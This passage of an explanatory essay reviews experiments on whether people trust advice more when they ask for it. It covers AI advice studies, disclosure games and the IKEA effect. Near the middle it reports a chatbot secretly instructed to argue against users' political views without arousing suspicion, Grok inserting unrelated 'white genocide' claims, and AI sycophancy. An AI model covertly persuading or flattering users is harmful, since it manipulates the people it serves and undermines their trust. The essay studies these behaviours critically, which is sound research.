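| Outcome bias: share choosing the worse route (points) | 32 | 26 | 10 |
| Anchoring: median estimate (births per day) | 23,600 | 9,600 | 800 |
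| Decoy: share choosing the cheap subscription (points) | 10 | 18 | 30 |

(BIT's own summary of the anchoring result gives 2,000 for the "shown" group, which is still far below the other two.)

For all four biases, choices in the "shown" group differed more from those of people without AI than choices in the "click for" group did. The advice improved people's decisions for sunk costs, outcome bias and anchoring, but worsened them for the decoy because Pip's advice was incoherent. Without the decoy, Pip could treat the expensive bundle as a pricing trick and steer people towards the cheap subscription, but with the decoy it could correctly identify the trick and still recommend the bundle.

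Greater total influence would produce this pattern, because good and bad advice both have more effect when more people see them. The figures don't measure how much people trusted each answer, since the "click for" averages combine people who opened the chat with people who ignored it.

It is also unclear whether participants in the "shown" group asked for the advice. BIT writes in its summary that they saw it by default, but in its description of the method that they had to send Pip at least one message before they could answer each question. If they had to message Pip, the experiment compared optional asking with compulsory asking. The second description seems more likely, because BIT attributes the high drop-out to the time and effort of being forced to engage with the AI.

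The uneven drop-out is a serious problem. Of the people who started, 94 percent finished in the group without AI, 83 percent in the "click for" group, 70 percent in the "shown" group and 65 percent in the reflective group. People who resented having to consult Pip may have left, and those who stayed may have been readier to take its advice. BIT's worst-case calculation for the missing people found that some of the effects could have shrunk substantially or even reversed.

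### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, came closer to a like-for-like comparison of requested and automatic answers. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would rarely be sensible. (Stronger models often answered most of these questions correctly.)

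In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI chose whether to see its answer to each question, while in the fifth the answer appeared automatically. The fourth and fifth experiments were otherwise identical. In both, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, while others had no money at stake.

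| | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no money at stake | 28% | 11% | 32% | 2% |
| AI on request, money at stake | 27% | 16% | 41% | 8% |
| Automatic AI, no money at stake | 27% | 7% | 35% | 1% |
| Automatic AI, money at stake | 27% | 14% | 39% | 7% |

People with access to the AI almost never answered "I don't know", whether or not they had to request its answers. They attempted more questions than people without access but got fewer right, so some must have accepted the AI's wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. They were also more confident. In an earlier experiment in the series, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 among people who could consult the AI and 30 among those who couldn't.

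People shown the AI's answers automatically did slightly worse than people who could request them, but this may be only because they saw more of the answers. People who had the choice requested the AI's answer for 88 percent of questions with no money at stake and 76 percent with money at stake. If they did as well on the remaining questions as people without AI, they were right on about 9 percent of the questions they asked about with no money at stake and about 12 percent with money at stake. People shown the answers automatically were right on 7 and 14 percent, respectively. By this rough estimate, asking for an answer made little difference to how likely people were to follow a wrong one.

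The comparison's weak point is its assumption about how well people did on questions where they didn't consult the AI. They may have skipped it when they knew the answer. If so, they did better than average on those questions and worse on the ones they asked about, which would make requested advice look more harmful even though they would probably have struggled with those questions anyway. The comparison also uses two separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to get automatic or requested answers. The groups without AI performed almost identically in both experiments, which at least suggests that the participants were similar.

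### When people ask for most of the answers

In the event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, by contrast, people copied the AI's plan about twice as often when they had requested it as when the researchers had assigned it to them. They requested plans for most events, so requested plans also had more influence in total. The invented example gave the opposite result only because few people in it asked for help.

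People who asked for the AI's text may also have checked the plan less, judging by how often they added a step the text had left out. When participants could choose, those who requested the text included the missing step in 15 percent of their plans, compared with 30 percent for those who declined the text. When the researchers randomly assigned who saw the text, people who saw it included 18 percent of the missing steps, compared with 25 percent for people who didn't.

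So the AI was associated with a bigger drop in checking when people had chosen to use it. But people who turned it down may already have been better planners, and the texts in the two experiments were missing different numbers of steps. People who saw a text without an important step also had no reminder to include it.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people who seek out AI advice are more likely to hand over the whole task. That could explain why asking seems to matter more here than in the film quiz. Copying an event plan saves several minutes of writing, while copying an answer about a football kit saves almost no time. If people requested the plan to avoid the work, copying it shows that they relied on it heavily, but not necessarily that they believed more strongly that it was good.

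### Advice that people switch off

Short experiments may overstate the influence of automatic advice, because in everyday life people can often turn it off. Mayer and Steyvers studied this in *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*, using an assistant they had designed to be annoying. In 40 trials of varying difficulty, 198 people watched moving grids and judged which column produced the most black squares. Some got no AI advice, some could request it, and others saw it pop up on every trial, on a random half or on the hardest half. The advice was right 80 percent of the time.

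Mayer and Steyvers report that people followed AI advice too often on easy trials and too rarely on hard ones. This result covers all the AI advice together, so it doesn't show whether people who asked for advice were better at telling good advice from bad. Participants with AI also gave fewer correct answers per minute than those without it. This may be partly because the advice was slow to arrive. Requested advice took 12 seconds to load, and a pop-up made people wait six seconds before they could respond and another six while the advice loaded. Even so, Mayer and Steyvers calculate that people would have done better with the AI than without it if they had used it only when it was worth the wait.

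*Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) compared different schedules for automatic advice from an assistant that people could switch off. The more pop-ups people had seen recently, the more likely they were to switch it off. They were more likely to switch it back on when the trials were hard, but they were slow to do so even when it would clearly have helped them.

If enough people switch off automatic answers, those answers can end up influencing fewer people than requested ones do. In the invented example, the automatic answer influenced 50 out of 100 people and the requested answer influenced 24. If 60 people then switch automatic answers off and half of the other 40 follow the next one, it influences only 20.

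## When is it reasonable to trust a requested answer more?

It can be reasonable to trust requested answers more than unrequested ones. Someone who volunteers a fact can choose one that suits them, while someone answering a question has to address what the other person wanted to know. If the speaker has a stake in what the listener believes, the same fact can be good evidence when it answers a question but almost worthless when volunteered.

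### Who picks the fact

Suppose you are considering a used car that, as far as you know, is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. The seller has the results of ten checks, on the brakes, the gearbox and so on. Each check comes out favourable with probability 0.7 if the car is reliable and 0.3 if it isn't, independently of the others. The seller wants to sell you the car but never lies about a result.

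You ask about the brakes, and the result is favourable. The probability that the car is reliable is now

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70

Now suppose you ask nothing, and the seller mentions that the brakes did well. A seller who looks through all ten results for a good one will find one unless all ten are bad. The chance of ten bad results is 0.3¹⁰ (about 0.000006) for a reliable car and 0.7¹⁰ (about 0.028) for an unreliable one. The probability that the car is reliable is therefore

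0.999994 / (0.999994 + 0.971752) = 0.507

The brakes are equally good whether the buyer asks about them or the seller brings them up. But this seller could have found something nice to say about almost any car, so it would be naive to trust the volunteered fact as much as the requested one.

The size of the difference depends on how many results the seller can choose from:

| Results to choose from | Probability the car is reliable if the seller mentions a good result | Probability if the seller has no good result |
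|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.507 | 0.0002 |

Several hand-picked facts can be weaker evidence than one fact you asked for. If you have time for three results and the seller picks three good ones, the probability rises to 0.62, which is lower than after one good result on a check you named. Three good results on checks you named would raise it to 0.93. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. In one equilibrium of that model, the seller always reports the most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

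Asking is one of several ways to stop the seller from hand-picking results. A good result on the brakes would also raise the probability to 0.70 if the seller had chosen a check at random, or if the law made every seller report on the brakes. Asking gives you little extra reason to trust an answer when the speaker doesn't care what you believe. The traveller's pop-up about the last train deserves as much trust as the requested reply, because the assistant had no reason to prefer one departure time over another.

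Listeners often don't know whether a speaker has an interest in persuading them. If you think the seller is equally likely to have picked a check at random or to have searched for a good result, the probability after hearing a good result is about 0.57. People do seem to allow for such motives. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with persuasion. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, include people's assumptions about marketers' goals in this knowledge. The employees who suspected self-serving motives behind colleagues' unsolicited advice may have been using the same kind of knowledge.

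### An experiment on who chooses

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested whether listeners do better when they choose which fact to see. The 540 participants played a card game in pairs. The sender saw two cards, each worth 1 to 9, and told the receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver then accepted or rejected the hand. Senders earned money whenever the receiver accepted, while receivers earned money for accepting good hands and rejecting bad ones. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in one version of the game and at least 9 in the other.

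| Share of correct decisions by receivers | Good hand: 11 or more | Good hand: 9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| No card shown | 52% | 64% |
| Receiver chose which card to see | 78% | 87% |
| Sender chose which card to show | 77% | 83% |

Seeing a card helped a lot, but the results differed only slightly depending on who chose it, and those differences could easily be chance. This fits the theory behind the game, in which the best result a receiver can achieve is the same whoever chooses the card. The theory builds on *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004).

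Receivers didn't need to choose the card themselves because they could easily allow for the sender's choice. Senders almost always showed their higher card, so if a sender showed a 5, the total was probably no more than 10. Receivers who chose for themselves saw the higher card less often but could catch senders lying about either card. Choosing the fact is likely to matter more when the speaker has many facts to pick from and the listener doesn't know what the others are.

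The case for trusting requested answers more therefore depends on three conditions, besides the speaker having a stake:

1. The asker picks the check without knowing its result, and without guidance from someone who does.
2. The answer is honest.
3. The asker notices if the speaker stays silent or refuses to answer.

### When the speaker steers the question

A speaker can influence which question people ask. In *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025), a seller knows which of a product's attributes are good, and a buyer can check only one before deciding. The seller can't prove anything but can suggest where to look. In one family of equilibria, the seller names the best few attributes, and the buyer checks one of them at random and buys if it is good.

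Suppose only one of a product's three attributes is good. A buyer who checks one at random finds the good one a third of the time. If the seller names the best two, the buyer finds it half the time, and if the seller names only the best one, the buyer always finds it. A buyer who understands this does no worse than one who checks at random. The risk is to buyers who don't realise that the seller influenced their choice.

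In the car example, the seller might say, "Ask me anything. How about the brakes?" If the seller suggested the brakes because that result was good, your belief should rise only to 0.507, even though you asked the question. The follow-up questions that some chat assistants suggest could steer people in the same way if the company had a stake in the answers. Askers can also undermine the first condition by asking leading questions.

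### Honesty and responsibility

If the seller reports every bad result as good, a favourable answer leaves the probability unchanged at 0.5. If the seller disguises half of the bad results, a favourable answer raises it to 0.57. Lying was common in the card game, where senders with bad hands told the truth about both cards only 12 to 23 percent of the time. Asking can even make an answer less honest, because the asker may reveal what they hope to hear, and AI models tend to be sycophantic.

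Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker who tells somebody something accepts responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe it from ordinary evidence. Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. If a colleague tells you it is noon, you are entitled to ask how they know, and they have misled you if they can't give a reason. You have no such claim on them if you only overhear them telling someone else.

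People sometimes avoid this responsibility by being indirect. In one of Hinchman's examples, Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother but knows that saying so will start a row. So he muses aloud that some of the remarks "did seem a bit cruel." He hopes Anna will come to agree, but since he hasn't told her she was cruel, she can't hold him to account for the claim.

This view supports trusting someone who speaks to you directly, but it gives little reason to trust them more because you asked. When Hinchman introduces the example about the time, the listener looks as if he needs to know it, and the speaker tells him without being asked. Asking may still help by making the speaker's responsibility clearer. A seller who answers "yes" when you ask whether the brakes are sound can't easily claim later to have been thinking aloud. It is less clear what follows for a chatbot, which may be unable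 to take responsibility for anything, although the company that runs it can.

One could reply that responsibility matters only as evidence that an answer is accurate, because people tend to be more careful when others can hold them to account. On that view, the extra trust is reasonable only if speakers are right more often when they are accountable for their answers.

Hinchman also notes that a remark can be more convincing when you overhear it than when somebody says it to you. Selection could help explain this, since a speaker who doesn't know you are listening can't have chosen the remark to influence you.

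### Noticing what the speaker leaves out

Listeners can learn a lot from a speaker with a stake in the outcome without asking questions, if they notice what is missing. In Milgrom's main model of a sale, the seller can withhold facts but can't lie, and the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is bad, so the seller does best by revealing everything that matters. If you know the seller has ten results and you hear about only six, all good, you can conclude that the other four are bad. The probability that the car is reliable is then 0.84, the same as if you had asked about all ten.

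Milgrom points out that the buyer must, in effect, be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." Buyers often can't, because they don't know how many checks the seller ran. They may also not be suspicious enough, even when they have reason to be. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders in a simple game chose to disclose favourable information and withhold the rest, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what the senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback.

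Asking questions doesn't help much if you ignore the ones that go unanswered. Suppose the car has three good results and seven bad ones. You ask about all ten, and the seller tells you the three good results but changes the subject when you ask about the others. If you count only the answers, you will put the probability that the car is reliable at 0.93, but it drops to 0.03 if you also recognise that each evasion means a bad result.

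A direct question probably makes an omission easier to notice, because you know what kind of answer to expect. But you can miss the omission if the speaker fluently answers a slightly different question. The speaker is then choosing which fact to tell you, as they do when you haven't asked.

### Answers with something added

A speaker can also answer the question honestly and add something else. If you ask about the brakes, the seller might say that they did well and that the gearbox did too. The seller could have picked that second result from any of the nine you didn't ask about. Together, the two good results should raise the probability to 0.71, barely more than the brakes result would alone. If you treat both as answers to your question, you will put the probability at 0.84.

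AI chatbots can add content in the same way. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether subtler insertions could change people's opinions.

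The researchers built a chatbot with features similar to popular ones and recruited registered voters in three American states. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it, and then the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

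Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question measure, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to be statistically significant, and the open effect was 0.36.

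One reason for the gap is that people in the covert group rarely saw the arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of their conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention. After five weeks, only a third had seen one. That share nearly doubled after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics, which shows how a platform can steer what people ask about.

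Rarity doesn't explain everything, though. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved the people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing may matter too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight afterwards, while people might have seen the covert arguments weeks before their effect was measured.

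It would be worrying if asking a question lowered people's guard against everything in the reply, because someone who asks for help with a budget might absorb a political argument they would have resisted in an advertisement. The small effect suggests that occasional covert remarks don't strongly influence people who use a chatbot in the ordinary way. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it about as much as everyone else did.

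But the experiment doesn't show whether asking makes people less wary, because no group saw the same remarks outside a reply to their own questions. The researchers assigned the open conversation, so it wasn't a requested answer. Participants who had that conversation were far more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet they changed their minds much more. Recognising the attempt evidently did little to protect them from a long, direct argument.

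An earlier test on the same platform is closer to the case of a slanted answer, because participants raised the subject themselves, though on instruction, and the slant was in the answer itself. The researchers paid them to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version improved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The larger effect could mean that people are less guarded about a subject they asked about, but it could also come from spending a whole conversation on it.

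## Does information weigh more when people uncover it themselves?

A car buyer has good reason to discount a fact that the seller volunteers, because the seller may have hand-picked it. If nobody could have hand-picked the fact, it should count equally no matter who found it. In experiments, however, people give more weight to facts they uncovered themselves. If asking a question feels like uncovering the answer, people could trust the answers they ask for more than they should.

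### Guessing what is in the urn

Conlon, Mani and colleagues tested this in three experiments with the same basic task (*Not Learning from Others*, 2026). An urn holds 20 balls, some red and the rest white. A computer picks the number of red balls, and every number from 4 to 16 is equally likely. A participant draws a ball, looks at it and puts it back, and does this 1, 5 or 9 times. A partner draws separately from the same urn. Each then guesses privately how many balls are red, and earns more the closer the guess is.

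A ball tells you equally much about the urn whoever draws it. To find out whether people treat it that way, Conlon and colleagues counted each person's "net red" draws (red minus white) and estimated this equation:

guess = α + βₒ × own net red draws + βₚ × partner's net red draws

Here βₒ is how much the guess rises for each additional net red draw a person makes, and βₚ is how much it rises for each one their partner makes. βₒ and βₚ are equal for someone who treats all the balls alike. The constant α is the guess when red and white draws balance, which should be about 10.

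Suppose you draw four red balls and one white (net +3), while your partner draws one red and four white (net −3). Together you have five of each colour, so the best guess for both of you is 10. You talk, and then you each guess alone. With the first experiment's estimates for guesses after a conversation, the average guesses would be

you: 10.73 + 0.56 × 3 − 0.24 × 3 = 11.7

your partner: 10.73 − 0.56 × 3 + 0.24 × 3 = 9.8

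You have had the chance to pool all your evidence, yet your guesses are still about two balls apart, each leaning towards your own draws. If the experimenter tells each of you what the other drew, and you guess before talking, your estimated guesses are 12.1 and 9.2, which are even further apart.

### Three experiments

The table shows how strongly guesses responded to each net red draw. The gap is how much weaker the response was to a partner's draws than to a person's own.

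| How people learned the partner's draws | Own draws | Partner's draws | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: Chennai, 500 people** | | | |
| Conversation | 0.52 | 0.24 | 54% |
| Experimenter told them | 0.52 | 0.07 | 87% |
| Experimenter told them, then conversation | 0.52 | 0.28 | 46% |
| **Experiment 2: Chennai, 292 people** | | | |
| Conversation | 0.45 | 0.06 | 87% |
| Experimenter told them | 0.59 | 0.25 | 58% |
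| Experimenter told them one ball at a time | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Experimenter told them before their own first guess | 0.58 | 0.34 | 43% |
| Experimenter told them before they drew | 0.74 | 0.34 | 53% |
| Watched the partner draw | 0.63 | 0.37 | 41% |
| **Experiment 3: online, 4,489 people** | | | |
| Written summary; clicked for own draws | 0.52 | 0.43 | 17% |
| Animation; clicked for own draws | 0.53 | 0.42 | 19% |
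| Animation; no clicking | 0.48 | 0.46 | 4% |

In the first experiment, people always learned their partner's draws second, and people tend to give later information more weight. For a fair comparison, the 0.52 is therefore their response to the second set in a round where they drew both sets themselves.

The gap cost participants money. In that solo round, each extra ball in the second set raised a participant's expected earnings by 3.31 rupees, while an extra ball drawn by the partner raised them by only 0.57 rupees after a conversation. Partners shared the payment for one randomly chosen guess, so neither could gain by hiding or ignoring information.

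Poor communication could explain the gap, but the evidence is mixed. The conversations lasted 48 seconds on average, and someone mentioned the colours they had drawn in only about half of those with usable recordings. But the gap was larger, at 87 percent, when the experimenter told people exactly what their partner had drawn. In the second experiment, the gap was larger after conversation, so it is unclear whether talking helps.

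Distrust doesn't explain the gap either. In one round of the second experiment, people sat beside their partner and watched the balls come out of the urn, and they still responded 41 percent less to the partner's balls than to their own. The pandemic stopped this experiment at 292 of a planned 800 people, so its estimates are rough. Two of its six gaps (38 and 43 percent) could be due to chance, though all six are in the same direction.

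The gap was much smaller among the online participants, who were from Britain and the United States and had nearly twice as many years of education as those in Chennai. But less educated people did not show a larger gap within any of the experiments, so education may not explain the difference. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the two sets of draws may have felt more alike online, where participants never met their partner and "drew" a ball by clicking on a picture of an urn.

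### What a click changes

The online experiment also provides the best clue to the cause. In two versions, people clicked to draw each of their own balls, and they responded 17 to 19 percent less to their partner's draws than to their own. In a third version, nobody clicked, and identical animations showed both sets of balls, with only a label to identify whose they were. The gap shrank to 4 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

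The second and third versions differed only in the clicking. Without it, people responded slightly less to their own draws (0.48 instead of 0.53) and slightly more to their partner's (0.46 instead of 0.42). Because people were randomly assigned to a version, the click must have caused the change, even though it gave them no control over which ball came out and no extra information. Calling a ball "yours" seems to have little effect unless you did something to get it.

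Clicking may not fully explain why people give their partner's draws less weight than their own. Counting net red draws treats one red ball the same as five red and four white, although the nine balls are better evidence that the urn is evenly mixed. Conlon and colleagues also fitted a model that uses all the draws and allows for random error in people's guesses. In that model, people who never clicked still gave their partner's draws about 22 percent less weight than their own, compared with 33 percent for people who clicked and saw the same animation.

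People don't seem to know that they respond less to their partner's draws than to their own. Afterwards, 77 percent of the online participants reported treating both sets the same, but these people still responded 15 percent less to their partner's. Doubling the payment for accuracy made no detectable difference, and neither did telling people that their partner wouldn't be guessing, which should have removed any sense of competition.

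Memory may play a small part. In a surprise test after the last round, 60 percent of people correctly recalled their own draws and 55 percent correctly recalled their partner's. Among those who recalled both, the gap was 9 percent, just short of statistical significance. But people with good memories may differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much forgetting matters.

### Too much weight on one's own draws, or too little on other people's?

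If people respond more to their own draws than to a partner's, they may trust their own too much or give the partner's too little weight. Telling which requires comparing both responses with the correct one. Conlon and colleagues calculated the guesses that would earn the most on average for someone who applied probability theory perfectly. In the first experiment, those guesses rise by about 0.72 balls for each net red draw in the second set.

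People underused both their own draws and a partner's, but they underused the partner's much more. Their response to their own second set of draws was 0.52, about 28 percent too weak. Their response to a partner's draws was 67 percent too weak after a conversation and 90 percent too weak when the experimenter told them the draws.

The results for Chennai are less clear in the model that uses all the draws. The correct weight in that model is 1. Estimates of the weight people gave their own draws ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 across the two Chennai experiments, many with large margins of error. Online, where the estimates are far more precise, people gave their own draws a weight of about 0.5 and their partner's about 0.35.

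The main problem is therefore that people neglect other people's information, which resembles a penalty for unrequested advice more than a bonus for asking. If people treat a requested answer like a ball they drew themselves, the extra weight might correct some of that neglect. Giving the draws more weight would usually have improved the guesses in these experiments because every ball was genuine, but extra weight can do harm when an adviser is sometimes wrong.

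### Paying for information

People usually give up time, effort or money to find something out, and they may give the information more weight as a result. This would be another case of the sunk cost bias, which led people in BIT's experiment to keep a hotel room they no longer needed. In *Paying is believing*, Robalo and Sayag (2018) found that the bias also affects beliefs. People changed their beliefs more in response to identical information when they had paid for it.

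*Paying is Believing* (Robalo and Sayag, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, describes the experiment. In each of 40 rounds, the state was either Left, with probability 0.4, or Right, with probability 0.6. The 166 students in Amsterdam didn't know which. They chose a number from 0 to 100, and the best choice was 20 if the state was Left and 80 if it was Right.

In about half of the rounds, they could see one ball from an urn of five. One of the five was black if the state was Left, and three were black if it was Right. After a black ball, the probability of Left is

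(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.18

and after a white ball it is 0.57. One group could see the ball free. A second group could buy a look for about 22 euro cents, and a third had to pay that price whether they wanted to look or not.

| Average number chosen | After a black ball | After a white ball | Without a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | 74 | 44 | 58.5 |
| Free | 66.8 | 41.8 | 54.9 |
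| Bought by choice | 71.2 | 38.0 | 56.2 |
| Compulsory charge | 71.4 | 35.3 | 56.0 |

Students who paid made choices that were further in the direction the ball indicated. Their choices were therefore closer to the best one after a black ball, but further from it after a white ball. When students saw no ball, the groups didn't differ reliably.

Students who had to pay for the information moved about as far as those who chose to, and choosing to buy had no detectable added effect. The cost itself must therefore have mattered, and selection alone can't explain why buyers moved further, even though people who value information more are more likely to buy it.

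In this experiment, unlike the ones with partners, people did give information too much weight. Robalo and Sayag estimated how much weight students gave to the ball, where 1 is the correct weight. The weight was 1.19 when seeing the ball was free, which is not reliably different from 1. It rose to about 1.74 for students who bought a look and 1.83 for those who had to pay.

Students in every group could choose whether to look at the ball. Those who were charged whether or not they looked did so only 74 percent of the time. The experiment therefore compares paid information with free information that people had mostly opened for themselves.

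### Paying for advice

In *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, Gino (2008) reports a similar effect for advice from people. Participants estimated the dates of events in American history, such as the founding of NATO, and then answered again after seeing another person's estimate. They knew the advice, free or paid, came from a randomly chosen participant in an earlier session.

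| Average weight of advice | Free | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: people chose whether to get advice ($4) | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Study 2: everyone got advice ($4) | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Study 3: people opted in, then a coin toss set the price ($0 or $1) | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Study 3: people opted in, then a coin toss set the price ($0 or $2) | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Advisers and participants were about equally well informed, so the best general policy was for participants to weight the advice and their own answers equally, at 0.5 each. By that standard, they gave slightly too little weight to free advice and too much to most paid advice.

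Everyone in that comparison had agreed to take advice and risk paying for it, and a coin toss decided who paid, so payers and non-payers should have been alike on average. The groups were small, though, with 46 people paying and 34 getting the advice free. How accurate people thought the advice was did not predict how much weight they gave it, which counts against the idea that they simply took a higher price as a sign of better advice.

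The first two studies also allow a rough test of whether choosing to receive advice matters. They used the same questions and advice, but people chose whether to receive the advice in one study and got it automatically in the other. Free advice had a weight of 0.46 when people chose it and 0.42 when they got it automatically. Selection can't have affected this comparison much, because 95 percent of people accepted the free advice. Still, a difference of 0.04 between two separate samples is weak evidence for any effect of choosing. The difference for paid advice was larger (0.72 versus 0.62), but only 56 percent of people bought it, so the buyers may have been unusual.

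Gino's results deserve extra caution. Simmons (2024) recounts in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* that a group of researchers alerted Harvard to evidence of fraud in four studies Gino had co-authored. The 2008 paper is not among them, because it has no co-authors. Gino denies the allegations. Chavez (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 and that a judge dismissed all eight of her claims against the university in November 2026. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider one of the claims. Robalo and Sayag independently found the same kind of effect, so the case that paying matters doesn't depend on Gino's data.

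### From drawing a ball to asking a question

Someone who draws a ball produces the evidence, while someone who asks an adviser a question gets evidence, or an opinion, that another person or a machine produced. A requested answer is like one's own draw because the asker did something to get it, but it is also like the partner's draw because it came from someone else. The experiments don't show which resemblance matters more.

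The conversations in Chennai are the closest case to people asking for information. People had to learn their partner's draws by talking, and they responded to those draws much less than to their own. This suggests that asking for information isn't enough to make it feel like one's own discovery. But Conlon and colleagues report only how often partners shared information, not who asked for it, and some pairs shared nothing.

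The participants also had no particular doubt to settle, and they didn't choose what to find out or whom to consult, unlike a traveller who asks about the last train.

The usual explanation for why people discount advice, which Gino summarises, is that they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's. This can't explain why people neglect a partner's draws, because the colour of a drawn ball, unlike an adviser's answer, doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. In another round of the first Chennai experiment, the experimenter told people their partner's guess and how many balls it was based on, which is much closer to ordinary advice. People gave that guess 85 percent less weight than their own second set of draws. Some of this discounting may have been sensible, since the partner could have been bad at guessing.

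Conlon and colleagues speculate that the same bias may lead decision-makers to underuse recommendations from AI systems. They also suggest having people take an action to uncover someone else's information, which would bear directly on the effect of asking. Online, people could click to reveal each of their partner's balls. If the response to the partner's draws rose from 0.42 to about 0.5, then acting to get information would matter even when someone else had produced it, and asking might have the same effect. If the response stayed at 0.42, then people would give extra weight only to evidence they had produced themselves, not to answers they had asked for. The experiment would also test for credulity only if some of the revealed balls were falsely reported.

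## Does effort spent on a question make the answer seem better?

The students in Robalo and Sayag's experiment gave a ball more weight when they had paid to see it. Outside the laboratory, getting an answer mostly takes effort rather than money. People work out what they want to know, put it into words, and reword it when the first reply misses the point. If that effort makes the answer seem better, people will trust answers they asked for more than answers they did not ask for, whether or not the answers are right.

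Psychologists have mostly studied how effort affects people's judgments of objects. The IKEA effect is the tendency to value something more because you made it yourself. To explain trust in answers, the effect would also have to make people think an answer they worked for is more likely to be true.

### Boxes, origami and Lego

In the first of four experiments in *The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2011), 52 students either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected a preassembled one. Each then bid on the box. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Students did best by bidding exactly what the box was worth to them, because their bid determined whether they bought it but not what they paid. Builders bid $0.78 on average and non-builders $0.48. The boxes were identical, so builders couldn't have tailored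 theirs to their own taste.

In the second experiment, people folded an origami frog or crane and bid an average of $0.23 for it. Other people, who didn't know who had folded the pieces, bid $0.05 for them. Outsiders bid $0.27 for origami by experienced folders, so the amateurs valued their own work about as highly as outsiders valued the experts'.

The third experiment used Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. The 118 students took part in pairs, and the members of each pair had different sets. Some received a set already built, some built theirs, and some built theirs and then took it apart. Everyone then bid against their partner for both sets.

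| | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received it built | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Only the students who built their set and left it assembled bid reliably more for their own. Among those who took theirs apart, the 14-cent difference in bids could be due to chance, even though they could easily have rebuilt the set.

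In the last experiment, 39 students assembled a storage box, but some had to stop two steps before the end. Students who finished bid $1.46 on average for their box, and those who had to stop bid $0.59. Norton and colleagues conclude that work adds value only when it succeeds. The experiment shows that finishing matters, but it doesn't show that unfinished work adds no value, because every student did some building.

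### Why would making something raise its value?

One explanation is effort justification, in which people value something more because they went to trouble for it. In a 1959 experiment, Aronson and Mills put women through a severe initiation, a mild one or none before they joined a discussion group, and those who had the severe one liked the group most. But effort alone doesn't explain the Lego bids. The students who built and dismantled their Lego did the most work, yet they bid about half as much as those who only built.

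Norton and colleagues therefore add felt competence. Finishing a task makes people feel capable, and the finished object is there to prove it.

Ownership is another possible explanation, since people tend to value things more once they own them. Having a set wasn't enough in the Lego experiment, where students given a ready-built one bid only 6 cents more for it than for their partner's. But people can feel more or less strongly that something is theirs, whoever legally owns it, and psychologists call this feeling psychological ownership. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth, 2017) again found that people pay more for products they assemble, and its results point to psychological ownership as the reason. This could also explain the Lego results, if building a set creates the feeling and taking it apart weakens it. The explanation is compatible with felt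 competence too, since people may feel that something is theirs partly because they managed to make it.

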